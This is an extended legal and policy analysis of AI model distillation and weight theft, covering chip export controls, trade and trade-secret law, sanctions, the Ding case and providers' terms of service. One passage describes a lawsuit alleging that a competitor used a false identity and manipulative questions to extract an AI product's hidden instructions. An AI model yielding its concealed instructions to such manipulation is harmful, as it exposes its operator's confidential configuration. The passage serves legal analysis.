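Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best American chips could still rent them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, and data centres there let Chinese customers use the chips over the internet. This appeared to be legal at the time, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

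The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, is meant to end the practice. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS thinks chips are likely to be diverted. The requirement doesn't apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the US, as long as the exporter files monthly reports. An exporter can therefore supply a Microsoft data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but needs one to supply a Malaysian competitor. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, with an exception for pre-approved parties.

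The restriction on renting applies to data centres in any country. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre provides, or will provide, Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the figure in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) and several other law firms' summaries of the regulation. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, for a score of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore

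$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760 \text{ H100 chips}$$

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the limit at 750 chips. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives 330, but for newer chips. Nvidia's B200 scores about 36,000, so 333 of them reach the same limit.

BIS tried to stop companies from avoiding the threshold in obvious ways. Operators must add up the capacity of data centres they have linked into one system. The rule also covers a customer from a third country that trains models for a Chinese company. If a data centre operator won't explain how it checks its customers, BIS presumes that the chip supplier knows about the forbidden use. Operators whose data centres already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.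 The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops.

Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS will consider each application on its merits, so the rule is not a ban.

To show how much this would hinder someone who copies models, the table compares the threshold with the earlier estimates of distillation traffic. The calculations are based on a copier training a model of 32 billion weights, answers averaging 2,000 tokens, and 750 H100s running at 40 percent of their rated speed. The last row instead divides DeepSeek's published total of 2.79 million chip-hours by 750.

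| Training job | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|
| One pass over the 16 million exchanges of February | About 6 hours |
| One pass over Alibaba's 151 million exchanges | A little over 2 days |
| The whole of DeepSeek V3, from random weights | About 5 months |

A copier could therefore distil the model on rented chips without coming near the limit. Someone with stolen weights would need even fewer chips, since 16 H100s can hold a compressed model with a trillion weights. The limit does constrain other work that takes far more chips, such as training a much larger student from scratch, running the long experiments that improve it, and serving millions of customers. A copy that few people can use is a weak commercial rival, though it may still meet an army's needs.

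Chip controls could also make distillation more attractive, because a developer short of computing power has more reason to buy reasoning that another company has already paid to produce. Anthropic argues the opposite, that copying on this scale itself needs advanced chips. Both effects are plausible, and nobody has published a measurement showing which is larger.

The limit on rented chips also seems inconsistent with the licences for sales. Commerce had approved Alibaba alone to buy a hundred times as many chips as a Chinese company may now rent from one data centre without a licence. Many chips will get through illegally too, and investigators are slow to find them. Two senators who proposed doubling the time limit for export cases to ten years said that smuggling operations frequently take more than five years to uncover and prosecute, IANS reported.

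A court may yet weaken the rule, because export law deals with sending things abroad, and a chip is not sent to the customer who rents it. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS itself once advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS more authority over such services. BIS supported the bill, which suggests that it doubted it already had that authority.

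BIS now argues that part of the practice has been illegal since 2023, because chips used mainly by a remote Chinese customer were always "for" that customer. It has told companies in violation to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call such claims about past arrangements contestable. BIS has a stronger legal basis for attaching conditions to the chips, which are American exports or products of American technology, than for regulating the renting alone.

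### China's objections and possible retaliation

Beijing objected to the rule the day after its release. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and interfering in China's trade with other countries, VOA reported. Ma Jihua, an industry analyst quoted by Global Times, complained that the US increasingly punishes presumed risks instead of proven violations. That fairly describes the Megaspeed listings, though export controls are meant to prevent transfers before they happen. Ma also expects the restrictions to speed up Chinese investment in domestic chips. If he is right, each new control slightly weakens Washington's future leverage.

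China can hurt American industry in return. Its suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the US was due to expire in late November, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the new controls if the two sides couldn't resolve the dispute, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China could also bring back its controls on rare earths, but Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, warned that this would wreck the trade truce.

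American chipmakers also object to the controls. Their trade association says customers abroad provided more than 70 percent of their revenue in 2025, and argues that excessive controls could make them lose important markets. Fear of Chinese retaliation and lobbying at home both favour delay, and the DeepSeek listing shows how long a delay can last. Pressure for stricter chip controls will probably grow in January, when the new Congress arrives. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats to push for them. The trade truce comes up for renewal the same month.

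## Trade law and trade-secret law

TRIPS, the intellectual-property agreement of the World Trade Organization (WTO), is already in force between China and the United States. It protects trade secrets and provides a way to judge complaints. But the WTO has had no working appeals court since December 2019, because the United States blocks the appointment of its judges, so a country that loses a case can usually avoid the consequences.

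### What a case under TRIPS would involve

Article 39 of the WTO's *Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights* (1994) protects information if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Governments must give the holder a way to stop others from dishonestly acquiring, disclosing or using it. A footnote counts breach of contract and breach of confidence as dishonest. The weights of a closed frontier model meet all three conditions. Answers sold to customers may not count as secret, whatever the customers have promised.

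TRIPS binds governments, so Anthropic couldn't use it to sue Alibaba, and the US couldn't win a case against China just by proving that Alibaba had copied Claude. The US would have to show that China gives owners of trade secrets no effective way to stop such copying. Chinese law forbids trade-secret theft, so the US would need evidence that the law fails in practice, ideally from American companies that had sued in China without success. No American developer is known to have sued there over distillation.

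A case starts with consultations between the two governments. If these fail, the complainant asks for a panel, and the defendant can block the first request but not the second. In a dispute over US tariffs, Brazil and the United States held consultations on 25 September 2026, and the US objected to Brazil's first request for a panel on 24 November, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). If the complainant wins and the loser doesn't comply, the complainant can eventually get permission to retaliate, usually with tariffs.

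The loser can also appeal. Since the Appellate Body has no members, the appeal stays pending indefinitely and the complainant never gets permission to retaliate. Trade lawyers call this an appeal "into the void", and most panel reports have ended that way, according to Lester's *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis*. The WTO's legal director counted 25 such appeals, four of them in the past year, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). In November Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to fill the vacancies. The US refused again because it believes the Appellate Body invented obligations the members had never accepted.

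If the US won a case against China, China could therefore avoid the ruling through a gap that Washington keeps open. The European Union is better placed because it and China both belong to an interim arrangement whose members send appeals to arbitrators instead. The arrangement had 61 members and had resolved two appeals by March 2026, according to the WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. One was a TRIPS case about Chinese court orders that stopped patent owners from suing abroad, in which arbitrators ruled largely for the EU in 2025. If Brussels takes up its complaint, a French developer such as Mistral therefore has a better chance than Anthropic of getting a binding ruling.

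Even a binding WTO ruling would come after a copied model had lost most of its commercial value. The WTO's timetable allows about a year from the first request for consultations to a panel ruling, and many cases take much longer.

### The 2020 trade agreement

The agreement that the US and China signed in January 2020 doesn't use judges, so it avoids the problem of missing ones. In its chapter on trade secrets, China promised to treat electronic intrusion as misappropriation and to let police open a criminal case before the owner has proved a loss. It also promised that once an owner produces reasonable evidence of theft, the accused company must prove that it didn't steal the secret. This could help a developer a great deal, because the evidence of how a copier trained its model is on the copier's own machines.

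Complaints go up through officials to the US Trade Representative and a Chinese vice-premier, over roughly three months. If the two sides can't agree, the complaining government may impose a proportionate penalty, such as a tariff. The other government is not allowed to retaliate if it accepts that the complainant acted in good faith. Otherwise, its only remedy is to leave the agreement.

This is fast by the standards of trade law, but the US has been reluctant to use it. The economist Chad Bown calculated that China bought only 58 percent of the American exports it had promised to buy by the end of 2021. The US imposed no tariffs under the agreement in response, even though purchases are much easier to count than thefts. When the US Trade Representative investigated China's compliance in October 2025, it used an American statute, Section 301.

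### Import bans, tariffs and sanctions

Section 301 is one of three tools the United States can use without China's agreement or a WTO ruling. Congress wrote the two oldest with physical goods in mind.

| Tool | What triggers it | What it can do | Effect on a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 337 of the Tariff Act | Unfair competition in imports, including goods made with stolen secrets | Keep the goods out of the US | None, unless the model arrives inside a device |
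| Section 301 of the Trade Act | A foreign government's unfair practices | Tariffs on goods; fees or limits on services | A percentage tariff on a free download is zero |
| Protecting American Intellectual Property Act | A foreign person's part in, or benefit from, significant trade-secret theft | Freeze assets, cut off loans and investment, refuse visas | Could stop payments to the company; unclear for free weights |

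Section 337 can apply to a theft that took place entirely abroad. The American company Amsted had licensed its secret process for casting railway wheels to foundries in China. A competitor, TianRui, hired nine employees from one of those foundries and began exporting wheels to the US. In *TianRui v. ITC* (2011), a federal appeals court upheld a ten-year import ban because importing the wheels caused unfair competition in the US, even though the theft had happened in China.

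A stolen model would usually escape the same treatment. In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), the same court considered digital models of patients' teeth that a contractor in Pakistan had sent to Texas over the internet. It held that the trade commission has power only over "articles", meaning physical things. Models that Americans download from a Chinese server, or answers they receive from one, aren't articles, but a robot or phone with the copied model installed would be.

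Under Section 301, the US can act against a government that protects intellectual property inadequately, even if that government complies with TRIPS. The US might therefore need to prove only that the Chinese government tolerated distillation, not that it ordered it. The tariffs the US has charged on Chinese goods since 2018 rest partly on a Section 301 investigation. A WTO panel ruled against those tariffs in 2020, and the US appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had too few members to hear the case.

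The evidence that these tariffs reduced theft is weak. In a 2024 review, the Trade Representative's own office credited them with some Chinese reforms but concluded that cyber theft had continued and in some cases become more aggressive. Tariffs also mostly affect companies that haven't copied anything, such as a Chinese furniture maker and its American customers.

A tariff on the model itself is now more plausible. WTO members had promised since 1998 not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, but the promise expired in March 2026 after Brazil and Turkey blocked an extension, according to USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026). IISD's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* notes that no multilateral commitment now prevents such duties. Kanth (2026) reported in *WTO* that the US and several other countries quickly promised to keep transmissions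 duty-free among themselves. The US could still tax downloads from countries outside that group, but several leading Chinese developers give their weights away, and a 25 percent tariff on a free download would collect nothing. A restriction on services, which Section 301 also allows, could limit paid access to a model running in China.

The third tool is sanctions. US Congress' *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023) requires the president to identify foreign persons who knowingly took part in, or benefited from, significant theft of American trade secrets that threatens national security or the economy. The president must then impose at least five of twelve listed penalties on each company identified. One of these is placement on the Entity List. "Knowingly" covers people who should have known, so a company that bought stolen weights from a hacker could face sanctions.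 The president can waive the penalties in the national interest, and the law expires in January 2030.

The act gives no power to block imports of goods, but its definition of goods leaves out technical data. It may therefore reach a downloaded model more easily than a railway wheel, the reverse of Section 337. However, the power to freeze assets comes from an older emergency-powers law that protects the import of "informational materials" such as books and films. A company could argue that published weights count as such materials, and it is hard to predict whether a court would agree.

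The government first used the act in February 2026, three years after it became law, against the Russian hacking-tool broker Operation Zero, its owner and a firm in the United Arab Emirates. According to the US State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026), an employee of an American defence contractor had stolen eight hacking tools from his employer. The National Law Review's *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions* reports that the broker's network had bought them.

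The second use, on 19 October, was the first against Chinese companies, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026). The State Department sanctioned Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, founded by the former Google engineer Linwei Ding, and the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three firms linked to it. According to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), the department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake. MiraclePlus denied having invested and complained that nobody had contacted it beforehand, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. The dispute shows how little the government has to prove in public before it acts. An investor that backs many start-ups has more to lose from banking restrictions than a small company like Zhisuan, so the case may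 make other investors ask where a founder's technology came from.

Beijing answered within a week with draft rules. They would let the Commerce Ministry bar a foreign company from trading with or investing in China if the company had infringed Chinese trade secrets in a way that threatened national interests. Steptoe notes that the ministry could act before any harm had occurred. Chinese developers that publish their weights have fewer secrets to lose, but their training methods and data would still count as trade secrets. The rules would also give Beijing a way to retaliate against American AI companies.

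### Stolen weights and the Ding case

American law makes it a crime to take a trade secret for the benefit of anyone other than its owner, knowing that this will injure the owner. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and its value must come from others not having it. Model weights on a guarded server easily meet both conditions. An outside hacker who copies them commits trade-secret theft as well as computer crime. The law also covers an engineer who takes weights they had permission to open, so it applies to insiders whom the cybercrime treaties do not cover.

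The best-known AI prosecution concerned know-how rather than weights. Ding, who worked on Google's supercomputing data centres, uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to the indictment described in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* The files covered Google's AI chips, its networking equipment and the software that coordinates thousands of chips to train a model. Meanwhile, he was negotiating with a Chinese start-up. He later founded Zhisuan, which circulated a document about replicating and upgrading Google's platform. Prosecutors said he also had an intern use his identification card to make it seem he was in the office while he was in China, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

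In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. Judge Vince Chhabria found too little evidence of this and threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August, but left the trade-secret convictions in place (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The ruling suggests that prosecutors will struggle to use the more serious charge against an engineer who steals to start a business, even one who hopes for state funding.

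On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Prosecutors had asked for 70 months and the defence for three months of home confinement, according to Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

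The sentence was above the standard range of zero to six months, though it looks short for what Chhabria called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Federal sentencing guidelines tie the range for this kind of crime largely to the victim's financial loss. A range that low suggests the court counted little or no loss, perhaps because Google still had its files and Zhisuan had built no rival to Google. Someone who stole model weights could benefit from the same reasoning if caught before anyone used the copy. A year in prison may do little to deter an engineer who expects a senior job and a stake in a company abroad.

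Companies can also sue, and *Motorola v. Hytera* shows that American trade-secret law can apply to theft abroad. Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, hired three Motorola engineers in Malaysia, who brought thousands of documents with them. Houston Harbaugh's *The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act* quotes the law, which covers conduct abroad if "an act in furtherance of the offense was committed in the United States". In 2024 a federal appeals court held that Hytera's marketing of the radios at American trade shows was such an act, so Motorola could claim Hytera's profits from sales around the world. A Chinese developer would run the same risk if it built a model from stolen weights and advertised it to American customers.

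But Hytera had hired the engineers in 2008, and Motorola did not sue until 2017. A radio design can still be worth money after nine years, whereas a language model would be long obsolete. An American judgment is also hard to collect from a company that keeps its money in China.

### Whether answers can be trade secrets

A provider that sues over distillation has to name the secret that the copier took. The answers themselves usually don't qualify, according to *“对抗性蒸馏”成新风险* (2026), a commentary published by the Chinese technology site Huxiu. The provider, after all, sells them to anyone who pays. The weights are secret, but the copier never gets them. The remaining argument is that millions of answers together reveal something that no single answer does.

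*Compulife v. Newman* gives this argument some support. Compulife ran a database of life-insurance prices, and anyone could get a quote from it online for free. Its competitors hired someone whose software collected more than 43 million quotes in four days. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that taking enough quotes could amount to stealing the database, even though each quote was public. Four years later the same court upheld a finding that the defendants had used improper means.

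Distillation is only partly comparable to *Compulife*. Each of Compulife's quotes was a piece of the secret database, so a competitor with enough of them had part of the database. A language model's answers aren't stored pieces of its weights, and a student model trained on them ends up with different weights. The student gains similar behaviour, which the provider shows to every customer. A court would have to extend *Compulife* considerably to treat that behaviour as a secret.

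Lying to open an account fits trade-secret law more easily. The statute lists misrepresentation among the improper means of acquiring a secret, and registering under a false name to get round a ban is plainly misrepresentation. The copier would reply that the same statute permits reverse engineering, or working out how a product was made by studying it. But that defence normally depends on an honest purchase, so it would be weak for a laboratory that used thousands of false accounts. The provider still has no claim unless the information was secret to begin with.

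The provider's best claim concerns reasoning traces that it deliberately hides. Hiding them is a reasonable protective measure, they are obviously valuable to competitors, and a customer who tricks the model into revealing them gets something the provider didn't sell him. OpenEvidence, which makes an AI system for doctors, made a similar claim in a lawsuit filed in Massachusetts in February 2025. It accused its competitor Pathway Medical of using a false medical identity and manipulative questions to extract the hidden instructions that steer the system. The complaint shows how a lawyer would frame such a claim, but not whether a court would accept it. Hidden instructions are also easier to claim than traces, because they are a fixed document that the company wrote.

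Proving that a particular set of answers improved the rival model would be even harder. The training records are in China, whose data-security law bars companies from giving data stored there to a foreign court without official permission.

### Hacking and fraud charges

American hacking law may also support a case against a customer whom the provider has expressly shut out, though it probably doesn't cover one who merely breaks the terms of service. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Facebook had told a company in writing to stay off its site and blocked its internet addresses. The company came back through other addresses, and a federal appeals court held that this was access without authorisation. A provider could strengthen any later charge by sending a similar letter to each laboratory it suspected, although the laboratory could still blame a reseller.

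Fraud may fit better because a prosecutor wouldn't have to prove that anything was secret, which is the largest obstacle in the trade-secret claim. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), contractors won work on Philadelphia's bridges by lying about who supplied their paint. The state got the repairs it paid for, but the Supreme Court held that fraud doesn't require an intent to cause a financial loss. A copier who poses as an ordinary customer and pays the full price is in much the same position. A prosecutor would still have to persuade a court that a model's answers are property, because the federal fraud statute covers only schemes to obtain money or property.

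何 reports that NSTM-4 expresses doubts about the hacking and trade-secret statutes. Those doubts seem right for campaigns run from China, mainly because the defendants are out of reach. American law could do more against resellers and false-account brokers in countries that extradite to the US.

### European and Chinese law

The EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets uses nearly the same definition as TRIPS, so stolen weights qualify as trade secrets there too. It lets people study and test a product that is available to the public. They may also study and test a product lawfully in their possession, unless they have a valid duty not to extract the secret. A European court could therefore give a provider's ban on distillation more weight than an American court would, but it would first have to decide whether a service that requires registration is "available to the public". The directive also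 forbids selling or importing goods that benefit significantly from a stolen secret if the seller knew or should have known about the theft, although the word "goods" fits downloads poorly, as it does in US law.

China's law looks useful on paper. Its Anti-Unfair Competition Law forbids taking trade secrets by theft, fraud or electronic intrusion, and in June 2026 China explicitly extended this protection to data and algorithms, according to Steptoe. A revision in force since October 2025 also forbids businesses from using fraud or bypassing technical barriers to obtain data that another business lawfully holds, if this harms the holder and disrupts competition. The data needn't be secret. This describes distillation through false accounts better than anything in American trade-secret law.

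Chinese courts have already protected an AI model from a competitor. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a ruling for the company behind Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, against the maker of a photo app. The app's model, which made users look like cartoon characters, matched Douyin's in structure and weights, and the court treated the copying as unfair competition. The case resembled weight theft more than distillation, and both companies did business in China. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude there, so it might struggle to show that distillation disrupted competition in the Chinese market.

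An American provider could still bring such a case. It would have to show a Chinese court parts of its logs, and it might well lose. But a lawsuit would test whether Chinese officials meant what they said in Chengdu about acting against intellectual-property theft. If the court refused to hear a well-documented complaint about stolen credit cards and thousands of false accounts, the US would have the kind of evidence it now lacks for a TRIPS case.

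## Contracts and terms of service

A provider that can't prove the theft of a secret may still be able to prove a breach of contract. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make their customers agree not to use their services to train competing models. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of breaching its terms of service but, as Gizmodo noted, not of anything definitively illegal. Such terms give a provider good grounds to close an account, but they are a poor way to get compensation from a copier in China, partly because of limits that Anthropic wrote into its own contract.

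### What the terms forbid

The table quotes Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement with business customers, and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*. A newer version of the OpenAI agreement took effect in January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to such documents. OpenAI's current consumer terms have a similar ban and also forbid customers from extracting answers automatically.

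| Provider | What customers may not do | Who may not be a customer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Use Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" | Anyone in an unsupported region, or under the control of a company based in one |
| OpenAI | "use Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services" | Anyone in an unsupported country or on a US restricted list |
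| Google | "use the Services to develop models that compete with the Services" | Anyone outside an available region |

OpenAI's ban applies to the output, so it covers a customer who bought answers for one purpose and later trained a model on them. Anthropic's ban depends on why the customer accessed Claude. A company that used Claude to write software for a year, then decided to train a model on the saved answers, could argue that it hadn't accessed Claude to train a model. But Anthropic's ban also covers competing products that aren't models, and it bars customers from helping anyone else build a competing product.

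OpenAI allows two exceptions. Customers may train models that mainly sort or classify data, if they don't distribute or sell them, and they may fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its service. Google has narrowed its ban over time. In March 2023, Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) forbade customers to develop any "machine learning models or related technology", even if these didn't compete with Google.

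All three bans would also cover DeepSeek's alleged use of Claude as a grader, which wasn't distillation in the strict sense.

### Exclusion by country and ownership

RTÉ reported that Claude and ChatGPT are unavailable in China, though some people there reach them through VPNs, which hide a user's location. Until September 2025, a Chinese company could also sign up through a subsidiary elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) barred companies controlled by owners in unsupported regions, wherever they operate, including any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. Anthropic's reasons included distillation and the risk that Chinese law could compel such companies to share data or help intelligence services.

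Suppose a Chinese company owns 60 percent of a Singapore firm, which owns 60 percent of a start-up. The Chinese company's indirect share of the start-up is only 36 percent, but it can outvote the other owners at both levels, so the contract's ownership rule would probably exclude the start-up. BIS has suspended its own ownership rule for the Entity List, so the contract is stricter than the government on this point. OpenAI's agreement requires customers to guarantee that they aren't on the Entity List, which rules out Zhipu and SenseTime.

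The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic's ban on China-controlled firms could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, among others. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reported that the ban could cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and called it the first such public step by a major American AI company.

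The rule evidently didn't stop copying, since the largest campaign Anthropic has reported, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, came eight months later. A company willing to give a false name can ignore an ownership test. But a Chinese-owned firm now has to lie or go through someone else to get an account, and either makes the breach easier to prove.

### A claim from start to finish

Suppose a laboratory in Shanghai pays a reseller in Singapore for access to Claude. The reseller opens thousands of accounts under false names, and the laboratory trains a model on Claude's answers. Anthropic notices the pattern, closes the accounts and wants compensation.

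To enforce its terms, Anthropic first has to find someone who agreed to them. The contract takes effect when a customer accepts it electronically or first uses the service, so the reseller is bound, but the laboratory may not be. If the laboratory's own staff opened the accounts, Anthropic could argue that they acted for their employer, whatever name they gave. If the reseller was an independent business, the laboratory never agreed to the terms.

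The same gap lets a copier buy answers from other customers. Variant's *License to Distill*, an essay from an investment firm, describes users who sell records of their own Claude sessions, for example through a browser plug-in. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, point out that the terms don't bind people who get the output from someone else. If a customer posts answers online, a competitor can train on them without having agreed to the terms.

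Anthropic could easily show that the reseller breached its contract. Anthropic forbids resale without its approval, and it would need only its own records and perhaps the reseller's advertisements. Proving that someone trained a competing model is much harder, because that evidence is in Shanghai. Anthropic could instead sue the laboratory for inducing the reseller to break its contract, but it would have to prove that the laboratory knew about the contract and meant to cause the breach.

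Damages are the weakest part of the claim. Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits for both sides and limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. The answers harvested in the February campaigns cost an estimated $640,000 in total, as calculated earlier, or about $27 for each of the roughly 24,000 accounts. If each account counts as a separate contract, Anthropic could recover at most about $27 per account on average. Even that is doubtful, because the customer paid for the answers and it's hard to name a loss that the contract doesn't exclude.

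A fraud claim might avoid the limit on damages. Both companies' contracts choose California law for customers outside Europe. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the state's supreme court held that a contract can't limit damages for wilful injury, though it can for a plain breach. Lying to open an account looks like wilful injury. Anthropic would then have to prove how much the lie cost it.

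OpenAI's agreement is better drafted on this point because it allows claims for lost profits when a customer breaks the ban on competing models, and lifts the liability cap for wilful misconduct. OpenAI would still need to show how many customers it lost to a particular copy. US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in profit a year, according to an anonymous source in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, but an industry-wide estimate wouldn't establish one company's loss. A provider could avoid having to prove its loss by setting the damages for a breach in advance. The social network X does this, charging anyone who collects more than a million posts in a day $15,000 per million. Courts enforce such sums if they were a reasonable estimate of the harm.

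The dispute would normally go to arbitration rather than court. If 45 days of negotiation failed, Anthropic or the reseller could take it to a single arbitrator in San Francisco. Anthropic could still ask a court for an injunction (an order to stop), but this would have little effect on a company with no staff or property in the US.

Arbitration helps with enforcement abroad. China and Singapore both belong to the New York Convention of 1958, under which courts enforce foreign arbitration awards with few exceptions. They can refuse if the losing party never validly agreed to arbitrate, and the Shanghai laboratory would surely argue that it hadn't. If Anthropic sued in an American court instead, the court would first have to accept jurisdiction over the laboratory, and the US and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's judgments. Chinese courts have enforced some American commercial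 judgments since 2017, so success is possible. But Anthropic is more likely to win a small award against a reseller that has already closed.

### Whether copyright law displaces the contract

An American defendant could also argue that the promise itself is unenforceable. Federal copyright law governs what people may copy, and it displaces state law, including contract law, where that law would give someone the same kind of control. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), Judge William Alsup in San Francisco dismissed X's suit against a company that had collected and sold public posts against X's terms. He held that X couldn't use its terms to build a private copyright system over posts whose copyright belonged to its users.

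A federal appeals court in New York had reached a similar result in 2022. The lyrics site Genius, which doesn't own the lyrics it displays, brought a contract claim against Google for copying its transcriptions. Genius had caught the copying by planting a pattern of apostrophes in the lyrics, but the court still found that copyright law displaced the claim. Henderson and Lemley compare that case to distillation and think clauses against competitors are the most exposed to this argument.

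Other courts are more willing to enforce contracts. *Position* (2026), a paper on the legality of AI training, relies on *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996). In that case, an appeals court in Chicago enforced a licence restricting the commercial use of telephone listings, even though copyright didn't protect them. No higher court has settled the disagreement for AI outputs.

One good way for a provider to distinguish *Bright Data* is to point out that anyone could read the posts in that case, whereas Claude answers only people with accounts. Alsup treated X's complaints about access to its systems separately from its complaints about copying, and rejected the access complaints because X hadn't plausibly alleged harm. A provider should therefore base its case mainly on access (false names, resale and evasion of regional limits) and less on what the customer did with the text.

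In June 2025, Reddit sued Anthropic in a California court for training on users' posts in breach of Reddit's terms. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that copyright law displaced Reddit's claims. A distiller sued for breaching Anthropic's own terms could cite that filing in its defence.

The argument matters because providers own little else that a distiller takes. American copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), and Anthropic's staff don't write Claude's answers. Even if an answer were copyrighted, both companies assign whatever rights they have in it to the customer. Anthropic does so only if the customer complies with the terms, so it could claim to have kept its rights in a distiller's answers, but those rights probably don't exist. Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright protects even the model's weights,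 which may be purely functional, and a distiller doesn't copy the weights anyway.

### No known lawsuit over distillation

As of early December 2026, no AI developer is publicly known to have sued anyone for distilling its model. A confidential arbitration could have escaped notice, though one against a Chinese laboratory would probably have leaked. Henderson and Lemley found in 2024 that providers had suspended accounts but never sought damages or an injunction under their terms. They took this as a sign that the legal case was weak, since companies of that size can afford to sue.

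In the closest contract case, Fastcase licensed a database of legal data to Alexi, which makes AI tools for lawyers, and later sued it for breach of contract and trade-secret theft. According to the law firm Proskauer, Alexi replied that the licence was never meant to stop it from using the data as source material for its AI product. Fastcase had a named customer and a negotiated licence, much more than a provider suing over false accounts would have, and the parties still disagreed about what the licence allowed.

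### What contracts do well

A provider can close an account without first winning a court case. Anthropic may suspend a customer if it "reasonably believes" that the customer is training a competing model, and it owes nothing for the resulting losses. OpenAI may suspend a customer without notice where necessary. Without such a clause, a paying customer could sue the provider for cutting off the service. Anthropic's terms also require customers to help it verify their identity when it reasonably asks.

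Contracts work best against companies that want to keep doing business with the provider. A cloud company that sells Claude to its own clients has a known address, plenty of money and a valuable partnership to lose, so a provider can require it to screen buyers and expect it to comply. An authorised reseller is in much the same position. Anthropic's ordinary customers are responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, so a legitimate software company has good reason to watch for users who are harvesting answers.

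A breach also supports action under other laws. TRIPS counts breach of contract as a dishonest way to get a secret, and H.R. 8283 relies on breaches of terms to define distillation. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to share information about distillation that violates their terms. People familiar with the arrangement said that uncertainty about antitrust law limits what the companies share.

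### Competition, research and the providers' own training

Providers ask customers not to compete with them, but the providers themselves compete in more fields every year. A company that builds a programming assistant on Claude may find that Anthropic sells one too. These non-compete clauses do more harm when every leading provider has one, because a start-up that dislikes Anthropic's terms finds much the same ban at OpenAI and Google. In *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude*, Jenkins (2026) asked whether distillation is "just healthy competition".

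Providers can reply that a company needn't help its rivals, and that fewer investors would pay for a frontier model if anyone could cheaply train on its answers. They also tolerate a good deal of distillation, and some let outside developers use it for products that don't compete with theirs. California law voids contracts that restrain people from lawful business, but in *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020) the state's supreme court told judges to weigh the harms and benefits of such restraints between businesses. A ban on cloning the service might well pass that test, though a ban on every competing product is harder to defend.

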